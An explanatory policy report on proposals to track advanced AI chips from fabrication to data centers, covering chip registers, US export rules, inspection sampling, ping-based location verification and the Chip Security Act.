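# Tracking advanced AI chips from factory to data center

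## What would be tracked, and why it can be

Proposals for AI chip tracking would have governments record the identity, holder and location of every advanced AI chip from the factory onward. This is meant to stop anyone from secretly gathering enough chips to train a powerful AI model. Most of the proposed tracking has not been implemented, but it would extend checks that the United States already makes to enforce its export controls.

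A government can inspect every data center it knows of, find nothing wrong, and still miss violations at a secret one. The proposals start from this gap. A government could search for hidden buildings, or it could count the chips, since a secret data center cannot train AI models without them.

### Chips, clusters and FLOP

In this report, an AI chip is a processor built for data centers that companies buy in large numbers to train or run AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. Gaming cards do similar arithmetic but don't count as AI chips here, mainly because they exchange data with one another far more slowly. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gives transfer rates of 900 gigabytes per second for an H100 and 64 for the RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card.

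A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Researchers measure its size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common setting for training. At half that rate, a single chip would need roughly 1,300 years to match GPT-4's run, and 10,000 chips would need 47 days. Developers therefore link chips into clusters that can work on one training run together. Because chips differ in computing power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents.

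### Why logs and training records need a list of chips

Shavit, then at Harvard, designed a scheme for checking whether anyone has broken an agreed rule on training, such as a cap on total FLOP. It has three parts:

- **On the chip:** firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, copies whatever piece of the model's weights is in the chip's memory at random moments. It stores a hash of that copy, a short code that in practice matches no other data.
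- **At the data center:** the owner keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and saved versions of the weights.
- **In the supply chain:** governments follow chips from the fab, the factory that makes them on silicon wafers, so that inspectors know which chips each owner has.

An inspector picks a chip, reads a stored code that identifies a model's weights, and asks the owner for a record of the training that produced them. Repeating short parts of the run would then test whether the record is genuine. Shavit leaves the details of a cheat-proof test as an open problem.

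Without supply-chain tracking, inspections can work perfectly and still miss a violation. Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips and keeps another 5,000 in a warehouse abroad. Inspectors choose which chips to check from the declared 10,000. Every log they read is accurate and every training record matches, while the company carries out a forbidden training run on the other 5,000. More inspections of the declared chips would not reveal the hidden ones.

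Shavit concedes that chips already in circulation weaken the scheme. By 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of them, many without the necessary security features, and governments might never locate some of them. Together with gaming cards, these chips set a minimum size below which inspectors could not reliably detect a training run. That minimum has probably risen since then. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimates that total sales reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

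### Two aims with different standards

Some people want chip tracking to verify rules on AI training. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods, proposes much stricter limits. Its draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would need to check that the other was complying.

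The other aim is to keep chips away from smugglers and from what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that a US rule of November 2026 already restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under an arms embargo and requires licenses for five more countries.

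Export enforcement can work with a less complete register than a treaty would need. In the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that officials cannot prevent all smuggling and should aim to disrupt the large rings. A register that accounted for 95 percent of chips would help them a great deal, but it might be close to useless for a treaty. The missing 5 percent of 20 million H100-equivalents would be a million, a hundred times as many as it would take to repeat GPT-4's training run in 47 days. Under a treaty, the party hiding chips may also be a government that controls its own customs service and police, rather than a smuggling ring.

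### How far the uranium comparison holds

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". It argues that both are physical inputs that take great effort to make, and that more fissile material allows a larger explosion just as more computing power gives a more capable model. The paper cites analyses that put the correlation between computing power and scores on standard benchmarks above 95 percent. A chip can be in only one place at a time and officials can count it, whereas algorithms and data are very easily copied.

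Chip production may even be easier to track than production of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere, compared the two. Each of the controlled goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking have only one.

The comparison between AI chips and uranium gets weaker once the chips leave the factory. Uranium is radioactive, so detectors can pick it up at a port, and inspectors can match its emissions to its chemical properties. AI chips emit no radiation, so tracking them depends on serial numbers and paperwork, and people can forge the paperwork.

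Possessing AI chips also reveals less than possessing highly enriched uranium, because the uranium has a narrow set of uses while the chips mostly do ordinary commercial work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had probably under 4 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Google and Meta account for a good part of the remainder, but a large stock of chips is not in itself a sign of a frontier training run, let alone a forbidden one.

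Old untracked chips gradually become less of a worry as they grow obsolete. But better algorithms counteract this by reducing the computing power needed for any given ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses an estimate of about threefold improvement a year. At that pace, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take roughly 1,000 two years later, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall that way.

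The most serious difference is that others can copy a trained model's weights and run them on far fewer chips than the training took. Sastry and colleagues see no parallel in nuclear proliferation, where weapon designs alone have often not been enough. They also point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it is the machine that does the processing. The centrifuge seems the better comparison, since controls on centrifuges work before enrichment and chip tracking has to work before the training run ends.

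### From design to resale

Tracking looks feasible largely because so few companies can make these chips. Epoch AI estimates that chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. Meta and Microsoft also design their own chips, but in much smaller numbers than Google or Amazon.

Most chip designers send their plans to an outside factory, or fab, where lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The most advanced chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. As of early 2024, the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of these machines, according to Sastry and colleagues. In 2020, TSMC of Taiwan did about 90 percent of contract manufacturing for advanced chips (process nodes of 10 nanometers and below) and Samsung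 did the rest, according to the same paper. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide in 2023 that could produce chips at 14 nanometers or below, the range suited to efficient AI training.

The finished wafer goes to a plant that cuts it into chips. Packaging then joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that hold an AI model's weights close to the circuits that use them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron made nearly all of this memory in 2025. Cutting and packaging involve more plants than fabrication does, which is why Shavit wants secure transport between steps.

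After packaging, more companies handle the chips. Chip designers often do not sell to the final user. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that every sale is another opportunity for diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user that the rules do not allow. Most chips that US companies sell abroad are also made abroad, so American police and customs officers may never be near them.

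Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Tracking could therefore cover most of the total if these five companies cooperated. By that estimate, the other 29 percent comes to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, spread over far more owners. Knowing who owns the chips is also not enough to know who is training what, because most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

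This concentration could also fade. Sastry and colleagues warn that export controls give China a strong reason to build a supply chain without American involvement.

### Which chips, and how many together

A tracking system has to specify which kinds of chip it covers and how many chips trigger an obligation.

To define which chips to track, Scher and Thiergart adopt the criteria in US export controls: total performance, performance density, and whether the maker markets the chip for data centers. These criteria exclude nearly all chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022, data-center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The boundary may not last, because researchers have shown that training AI across gaming cards is possible, though slow and expensive.

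Rules and proposals differ widely on how many chips should trigger oversight. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s in one data center. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Anything larger would have to be in a declared and monitored facility, so the rule would cover three standard eight-chip servers in the same building but not two.

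They chose 16 partly by working backward from training time. An H100 runs about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. Sixteen of them running at half their maximum 8-bit rate perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP, where the treaty's monitoring begins, in about a week, and the banned level of 10²⁴ in two years. The table extends that calculation to larger clusters. Its third column divides the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 by each cluster size, which gives an upper limit on the number of clusters.

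| H100-equivalents in cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Most clusters possible | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 200 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 2,000 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 20,000 | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 200,000 | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | 1.25 million | Likely to be challenging |

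A high threshold is cheap to administer but easy to get around. Scher and Thiergart describe a government that splits 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 each and links them over long-distance networks. Even if this raised the cost of the run by 30 percent, a state intent on cheating could afford it. This is one of their reasons for tracking chips rather than data centers. Another is that more than 80 percent of data-center electricity goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who visited every large data center would waste most of their time and sometimes enter classified facilities.

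A low threshold puts the burden on many more people. The draft treaty would cover a university laboratory with three eight-chip servers, worth about $750,000 at 2025 prices. Its government would have to list the chips in a register and update the entry every 90 days. Moving them would require 14 days' notice and the approval of an international body. The laboratory might also have to hand over the machines to a larger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this especially onerous, since cloud customers already work this way.

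Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale computing. They worry that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse a chip registry, and that detailed reports on who has how much computing power would attract spies. Shavit rejects any extension to personal computers on ethical grounds. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge the costs to privacy but expect the danger from AI to outweigh them in most cases. Much of this disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is, and a threshold of 16 is hard to justify without something like the institute's view of that likelihood.

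The threshold also depends on whether the concern is a fixed level of ability or whatever is most advanced at the time. If a model as capable as today's best would still be dangerous in five years, the threshold will have to keep falling as algorithms improve, and the draft treaty already allows for a cut to 8. If the concern is the most advanced models, a high threshold could work for longer, because the largest training runs may still need very large clusters.

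Even the strictest threshold leaves some chips not covered, and somebody could buy many sets of 16 and connect them later. The draft treaty therefore calls for governments to watch sales and accumulation below the threshold too. To do that, they need records of individual chips, preferably starting before the first sale.

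## Building the register from the factory to the first owner

Shavit would start these records at the fab. Governments would count what each fab makes, follow the wafers and the dies cut from them to the packaging plant, and tie each finished chip's permanent ID to its first owner. From then on, the owner would report resales and damage. Shavit calls the result a chip-owner directory.

### Counting at the fab

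Shavit expects counting the chips to be fairly straightforward because so few fabs can make them. Inspectors could monitor key machines continuously by video, a method already used to oversee nuclear fuel production. A country might still build a fab in secret, so governments would also need to track where lithography machines go.

Wafers are easy to count, but inspectors can't work out the number of working chips from the wafer count alone. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 large dies and 45 of them pass testing. A plant that reported 44 could keep one working chip per wafer, or 10,000 chips from 10,000 wafers. Inspectors would need to see the test results and find out what happens to the rejects.

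A fab also doesn't always know what it is making. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a US Commerce Department export-control rule, notes that a fab's contract may bar it from analyzing the customer's design files, and that performance is hard to judge even from the files. It also describes how a customer can order a die with slightly fewer transistors than the number that raises suspicion (50 billion in earlier US guidance) and have another company package it into a product above the legal limit.

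The bureau now relies on two facts that are easier to verify. The fab knows which manufacturing process it used, and the packaging company can confirm roughly how many transistors the finished product contains. An international count would probably also need packaging plants to confirm transistor numbers.

### A permanent ID, and TSMC's records

Giving every chip an ID may need no new technology. The blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, by nacicankaya, describes Electronic Chip ID, an industry standard from 2013. During wafer testing, the fab blows one-time fuses in each die to record an ID, which typically gives the die's production lot, wafer and position on that wafer. An inspector can read the ID by connecting a standard adapter to test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip's package.

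Somebody with electrical access to the chip could blow more fuses and spoil the ID. Changing it to a chosen value would mean stripping off the package and rebuilding the circuit with an ion beam. Forging thousands of IDs therefore looks impractical, but spoiling thousands may be feasible, so inspectors would have to treat an unreadable ID as suspicious in itself.

From this, nacicankaya concludes that TSMC already has a record of every AI chip it has made. The title's "most definitely" is too strong, and the post itself uses the weaker "in all likelihood". Its evidence is that the standard exists and that fabs have good reasons to trace defects to particular wafers. That makes a record likely, but nacicankaya cites no confirmation from TSMC.

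Such a record would list dies. One product can contain several, so somebody would have to match the dies to packaged chips and then to servers. The record would omit chips from Samsung and Chinese fabs, and it would not show where any chip went after it left the factory. It would still be very useful because it would give a total that later entries have to add up to.

In the post, nacicankaya worries most about tampering. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing process secrets. An insider who can do that might also be able to alter production records. nacicankaya wants TSMC to publish a hash of the whole record each time it adds a batch. The IDs would stay secret, but changing an old entry would produce a different hash.

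This costs almost nothing and seems worth doing, but it protects only against later rewriting. If TSMC originally left chips out, the hash would still match the incomplete record. nacicankaya finds that scenario contrived, because somebody would have had to hide chips before governments had much reason to. That seems right for chips already made, but less convincing for chips made under a future treaty, which would need inspectors at the fab.

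### Handing chips on

Under Shavit's plan, the most recent holder is responsible for anything that goes missing between the fab and the data center. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adopts the same rule and argues that it gives every company in the chain a strong incentive to detect and discourage diversion.

Suppose a packaging plant hands over 1,000 chips to a server manufacturer, which signs for all of them after opening one crate. If 100 turn out to be missing a month later, the server manufacturer is responsible, even if a thief took them before delivery. This is harsh, but it gives the receiver a reason to count before signing. nacicankaya points to a 2019 scheme by Zhang and Guin in which each holder adds a digital signature to the chip's ID. A signature proves that a company accepted responsibility for a chip, but not that the chip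 was in the crate.

The rule works less well if the last holder is a shell company. The Bureau of Industry and Security has seen persistent attempts to get around its controls through shell companies and intermediaries. If a shell company buys 2,000 chips, resells them and dissolves, the register will show which company is responsible, but that company can no longer be fined. Sellers therefore need some duty to check their buyers. These checks could include questions like those in the bureau's questionnaire for fabs, such as whether a freight forwarder appears as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

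Once a chip reaches its final owner, the owner's name goes into the directory next to the chip's ID. Shavit would exempt individuals who buy a few data-center chips, as long as they hold only a small fraction of the total. Inspectors would test the directory by checking a random sample of chips, and would open an investigation if one owner reported losing many.

An owner can easily get a chip off the register by declaring it dead, because nobody looks for a dead chip. To prevent secret resale, Hendrycks and colleagues would require verified decommissioning of any chip declared inoperable or obsolete, as with chemical or nuclear materials. If owners wrote off 1 percent of 10 million chips in a year, officials would have to confirm the destruction of 100,000 chips.

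### Who would keep the register

Companies already have much of the information the register needs. Belfield thinks a minimal registry could run on reports from only six of them: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. These six could start quickly, and they cover a large part of the supply chain. But they don't include resellers and smaller cloud companies, where chips are most likely to become untraceable. Companies also can't compel their customers to report a resale, and a seller may be reluctant to find out that a good customer is smuggling chips.

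A government could require those reports. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that anyone selling high-end AI chips apply for a license that identifies the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Companies with strong compliance records might be exempt if they notified the authorities of every resale or relocation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to be quick to introduce because the Bureau of Industry and Security already issues export licenses. The exemption seems to matter more than the license because its notifications would produce a continuing record, whereas a license describes what the parties intended at the time of sale.

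One government's register would be enough to pursue smugglers but would do little to reassure a rival. China could not check what the United States had entered about its own chips, and the United States would have no entries for chips that Chinese companies design, make and use at home.

For this reason Shavit wants an international consortium to monitor the supply chain, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites on behalf of its member states. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also calls for a global registry, as part of a system for halting large training runs. No such body exists, and Belfield thinks institutions of this kind may take years or decades to build.

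Under Belfield's plan, the United States and its allies would first set up the registry to strengthen export controls, then tie it to an international AI agency and withhold advanced chips from countries that stayed out. Belfield admits that China could see this as hostile, but argues that it would at least give China a way to buy advanced chips again, which the controls in force when he wrote blocked entirely.

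A national register that could later become international seems the most realistic of these options. If the government keeping it regularly published hashes of the entries, as nacicankaya proposes for TSMC, a later agency could at least confirm that nobody had rewritten the early ones.

### Balancing the books

*Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, a short forum post, describes the aim as stock-and-flow accounting. Holders would declare in real time which numbered chips they have, with penalties for undeclared transfers. The post lists fissile material, firearms and cars among the things governments already track this way.

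Nuclear material accountancy is the closest model for a treaty. The operator of a nuclear plant takes the opening stock, adds receipts, subtracts shipments and other removals, and compares the result with a physical count. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". It judges how much a loss matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium.

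The same sum for a cloud company's chips over a year might look like this:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Held at the start | 100,000 |
| Received | + 20,000 |
| Shipped to others | − 5,000 |
| Scrapped | − 500 |
| Expected at the end | 114,500 |
| Counted | 113,900 |
| Left to explain | 600 |

The 600 missing chips may have an innocent explanation. Technicians may have thrown away dead chips without logging them, or some chips may have been on a truck on the day of the count. Chips are easier to account for than uranium because they can be counted exactly. Operators have to weigh and sample uranium, which introduces some error, and it can stick to the inside of pipes. With a register of chip IDs, inspectors could also identify which 600 are missing.

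IDs also prevent a company from hiding missing chips by borrowing others. A company that is 600 chips short could borrow 600 from another site for the day of the inspection, and the count would be correct. But scanning the IDs would show that the register lists the borrowed chips at a different site.

Whether 600 chips matter depends on what the register is for. If they are H100s, they could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days at the rates used earlier, but they would need more than two years to repeat GPT-4's training run. Governments therefore can't set a significant quantity for chips until they decide which training runs worry them.

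Small errors also add up. If the world stock were 10 million chips and the register were wrong by 0.5 percent, which is slightly better than the cloud company managed, 50,000 chips would be unaccounted for. That many H100s could repeat GPT-4's training run in under ten days. Somebody could take 50 chips from each of 1,000 data centers, and each site might dismiss its loss as a clerical error. Annual counts would come too late to stop such a short run, so the register depends on prompt reports of every transfer.

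### What US export rules already record

The United States already collects some of this information, though it designed its rules to stop particular sales and not to count chips.

The foundry rule of January 2025 comes closest to a count at the fab. Fabs must file quarterly reports with the Bureau of Industry and Security on the advanced AI chips they make for "authorized" designers, giving the designer, the product and the quantity sold. But they don't have to report chips made for 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon, which together design most of the world's AI chips. Fabs also stop reporting on a designer once the bureau approves it, so the count becomes less complete as the bureau approves more designers.

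This makes sense for a rule meant to catch unfamiliar customers with disguised designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said it may impose reporting on approved designers if they raise security concerns, so extending the count to Nvidia might not require an entirely new system. The rule is in force, and the bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives designers until December 31, 2026 to apply for approval. After that, those that have applied can keep their authorized status for up to 180 days.

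Sales of Nvidia's H200 to China are subject to more detailed conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, allows case-by-case licenses for the H200 and similar chips. The exporter must state how many units it has shipped to US customers, and the total performance of the chips shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total shipped to those customers. The exporter must also describe the buyer's security and customer checks and list any remote users from China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

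Before export, every shipment goes to an independent laboratory in the United States, which confirms the chips' performance. The laboratory would be a convenient place to record each chip's ID, but the rule doesn't require this, and the laboratory may test only a sample. The rule also doesn't require regular reports after delivery, a gap that the proposed Chip Security Act is partly meant to close.

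*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could get just under a million H200s this way. The bureau expects about 100 more license applications a year, which would average roughly 10,000 chips each if buyers took the full amount in one year. Tang and Tran also warn that the conditions are hard to audit in China, where a buyer can redirect chips after import or hide the real user behind a shell company.

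The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 would have gone much further by requiring a license or an exception for exports of advanced AI chips to any country. It would also have built on the validated end-user program, which the Commerce Department opened to data centers in 2024. An operator goes through vetting once, providing details of its ownership and record-keeping, and can then receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. The program covers only operators that apply. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, some of the Diffusion rule's security duties for these operators were due to start in January 2026. But the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, which it never enforced.

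The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion rule in November and replaced it with narrower controls. Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, because the bureau sees a high risk of diversion there. Sales to buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. The government should therefore now learn of most legal sales to these five countries from license applications or exporters' reports.

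The same rule covers chips rented remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a license is necessary if the exporter knows that a data center will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A license is also necessary if the data center takes on such customers later. Data centers that already had such customers on November 19, 2026, have 90 days to get a license.

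The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. The rule counts linked data centers together, but a customer could rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted thought that if a customer could split a job across ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower.

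These records cover almost none of the chips that Americans buy and use in the United States, because export rules apply only when a chip goes abroad or changes hands there. Even President Biden's revoked order on large clusters did not require companies to report individual chips.

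## Checking that chips are where the register says

A register goes out of date as soon as somebody moves a chip without reporting it. Authorities can check the entries by sending inspectors to a sample of the chips, or by timing the chips' replies to signals from servers at known locations. An inspector learns more about each chip, but timing checks can cover far more chips for the same money.

### Inspecting a sample

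An inspection in Shavit's scheme has three steps. The inspector first compares the chip's serial number with the one in the register, which shows that the owner still has that chip and hasn't secretly resold it. The inspector then matches the log of hashes against the owner's training records. Finally, the inspector looks for tampering. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic security, but most ways of doing so leave damage that is very hard to hide. The inspection can take place at the data center or at a neutral site, where the owner sends the server after removing the storage drives.

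Inspectors don't have to check every chip, because a large training run leaves traces on thousands of chips and one is enough to expose it. Shavit gives a formula for how many they need, which is easier to read in two parts:

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) × Tₘ / T

Here q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating log. The table explains the other symbols and gives their values for one row of Shavit's results.

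| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each period | About 62 |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the training run | 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| a | FLOP one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (roughly an H100 at full 16-bit speed) |
| T | Length of the run | 30 days |
| Tₘ | Length of the inspection period | 30 days |
| C | Chips the owner has | 100,000 |
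| f | Average number of snapshots a chip logs per day | 0.1 |

At these values the run occupies about 3,800 chips for 30 days, or 3.8 percent of the owner's stock. About 95 percent of those chips would log at least one snapshot, so q is 3.6 percent. If inspectors pick 62 chips at random, the chance that none of them holds a snapshot from the run is about 10 percent. That makes roughly 760 inspections a year. The paper gives 771, apparently because it uses an approximation for the logarithm.

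The 90 percent figure applies to a run that continues to twice the limit, since a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't show a violation. To catch runs at the limit, inspectors can put half the limit into the formula, which doubles their work. Spreading a run over more months and fewer chips barely helps a cheater avoid detection, because each chip then goes through more rounds of sampling.

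Several companies could also contribute a few chips each to a secret training run. To catch this, Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as a single stock, which would require many more inspections. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections per inspector each year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

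The stock of chips and the largest training runs have both grown since then. The next table repeats the calculation for the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, with Shavit's other assumptions unchanged. The first row assumes a run 25 times the size of GPT-4's, which is only a plausible guess at a current frontier run because leading developers rarely publish the size of their runs.

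| Run to catch | H100s it would occupy for 30 days | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 193,000 | 3,000 | 3 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4) | 7,700 | 76,000 | 76 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft treaty's limit) | 390 | 1.5 million | 1,500 |

Three inspectors would surely be too few in practice. They would have to check 250 randomly chosen chips a month, possibly in 250 different buildings, and Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips a year per inspector works best if owners bring the chips to a central place. If the stock doubles, the number of inspections doubles too. Still, by these estimates, sampling would need few inspectors for frontier runs, but at the draft treaty's limit it would need more than five times as many as the IAEA had in 2021.

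All of this assumes that chips run the logging firmware, which is still a proposal. It also assumes that the register is complete, because inspectors never sample a chip that isn't in it.

Checking only that chips are present is simpler and needs no special firmware. The cloud company in the earlier example was missing 600 of its 114,500 chips. Inspectors would need to ask for about 440 registered chips, chosen at random, to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing. US officials already make such visits to some foreign buyers, called end-use checks, and Nvidia also visits customers after delivery.

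### Timing a reply

Ping-based location verification replaces most of these visits with a measurement, which works like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a message containing a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and notes how long the reply took.
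4. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance.
5. Other landmarks repeat the test, and the chip must be somewhere within all of their limits.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 8 milliseconds. The signal had at most 4 milliseconds to travel each way, and light covers about 1,200 kilometers in that time. The chip cannot be in mainland China, because the nearest point there is about 2,200 kilometers from Singapore and a reply would take more than 14 milliseconds.

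An owner can add delay to a chip's reply but can't remove it, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but not nearer. A quick reply is therefore good evidence of a chip's location, but a slow one is much weaker evidence because it could come from a smuggled chip or a congested network. Signals in optical fiber travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, so a chip that is where the register says needs a landmark fairly close by to confirm it.

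The same reply would not show that the chip is in Singapore, because Jakarta and all of peninsular Malaysia are also within 1,200 kilometers. More landmarks would narrow the area, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell countries apart, but not neighboring data centers.

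The key is probably the weakest point. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key, and a reply would then no longer prove where the chip is. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. Their method recognized up to 100 percent of chips in small tests, but it would have to work across millions of chips and against people trying to fool it.

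A smuggler can also keep the chip offline. The authority then knows which chip has stopped replying and who was last responsible for it. But some legitimate data centers keep their chips off the internet for security, so someone would have to check those in person.

### How the idea developed

*Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made an early case for using security features on AI chips to enforce export rules. Later that year, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, concluded that timing chips' replies would be harder to fake than GPS and, though much less exact, still precise enough for export enforcement. GPS signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data center, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification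 is the new export control battleground*.

The institute thought that software alone could check the location of existing chips for less than $1 million. That seems to cover only developing the update. Running landmarks for years and following up suspicious results would cost more, and the most detailed study since then suggests a higher total.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown's CSET, compares five ways to check a chip's location: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and ping-based methods. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate.

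The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the other method. This is a strong result, but it depends on the simulation's assumptions about how smugglers behave, and the researchers concede that nobody can know how many smugglers the method would deter.

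CSET recommends a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It judges the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and says the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. Location verification would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it would not stop it.

If each reseller had to check its own sales, responsibility could get lost as a chip changed hands. CSET therefore wants one body to know where every chip is supposed to be, in effect keeping a register of exported chips. It also wants an independent organization approved by the Bureau of Industry and Security to run the servers.

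### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Senate version required chips to have security mechanisms, such as periodic check-ins with a server, before export, and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use. The bill set a 180-day deadline for the location requirement. It also allowed, but did not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

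The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the text lists periodic on-site audits and inventories. Ping-based verification is another option. The department would choose which to require, and requiring one would be enough.

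Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out a menu of checks that governments might be able to introduce in about a year. CSET likewise recommends starting with several permitted methods. After a testing period, the department could either require the methods it finds most suitable or keep the choice open. The risk is that it permanently accepts inventory software, which CSET does not consider secure enough.

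Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. This matters less for a chip that a smuggler has sold for good, which would be missing on any date, than for one the owner can bring back for the day. It also matters more if inspectors want to see what the chips are doing. The department could fix this in its regulations by requiring audits at short notice.

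Like the existing export rules, the bill would not cover chips that American companies use at home.

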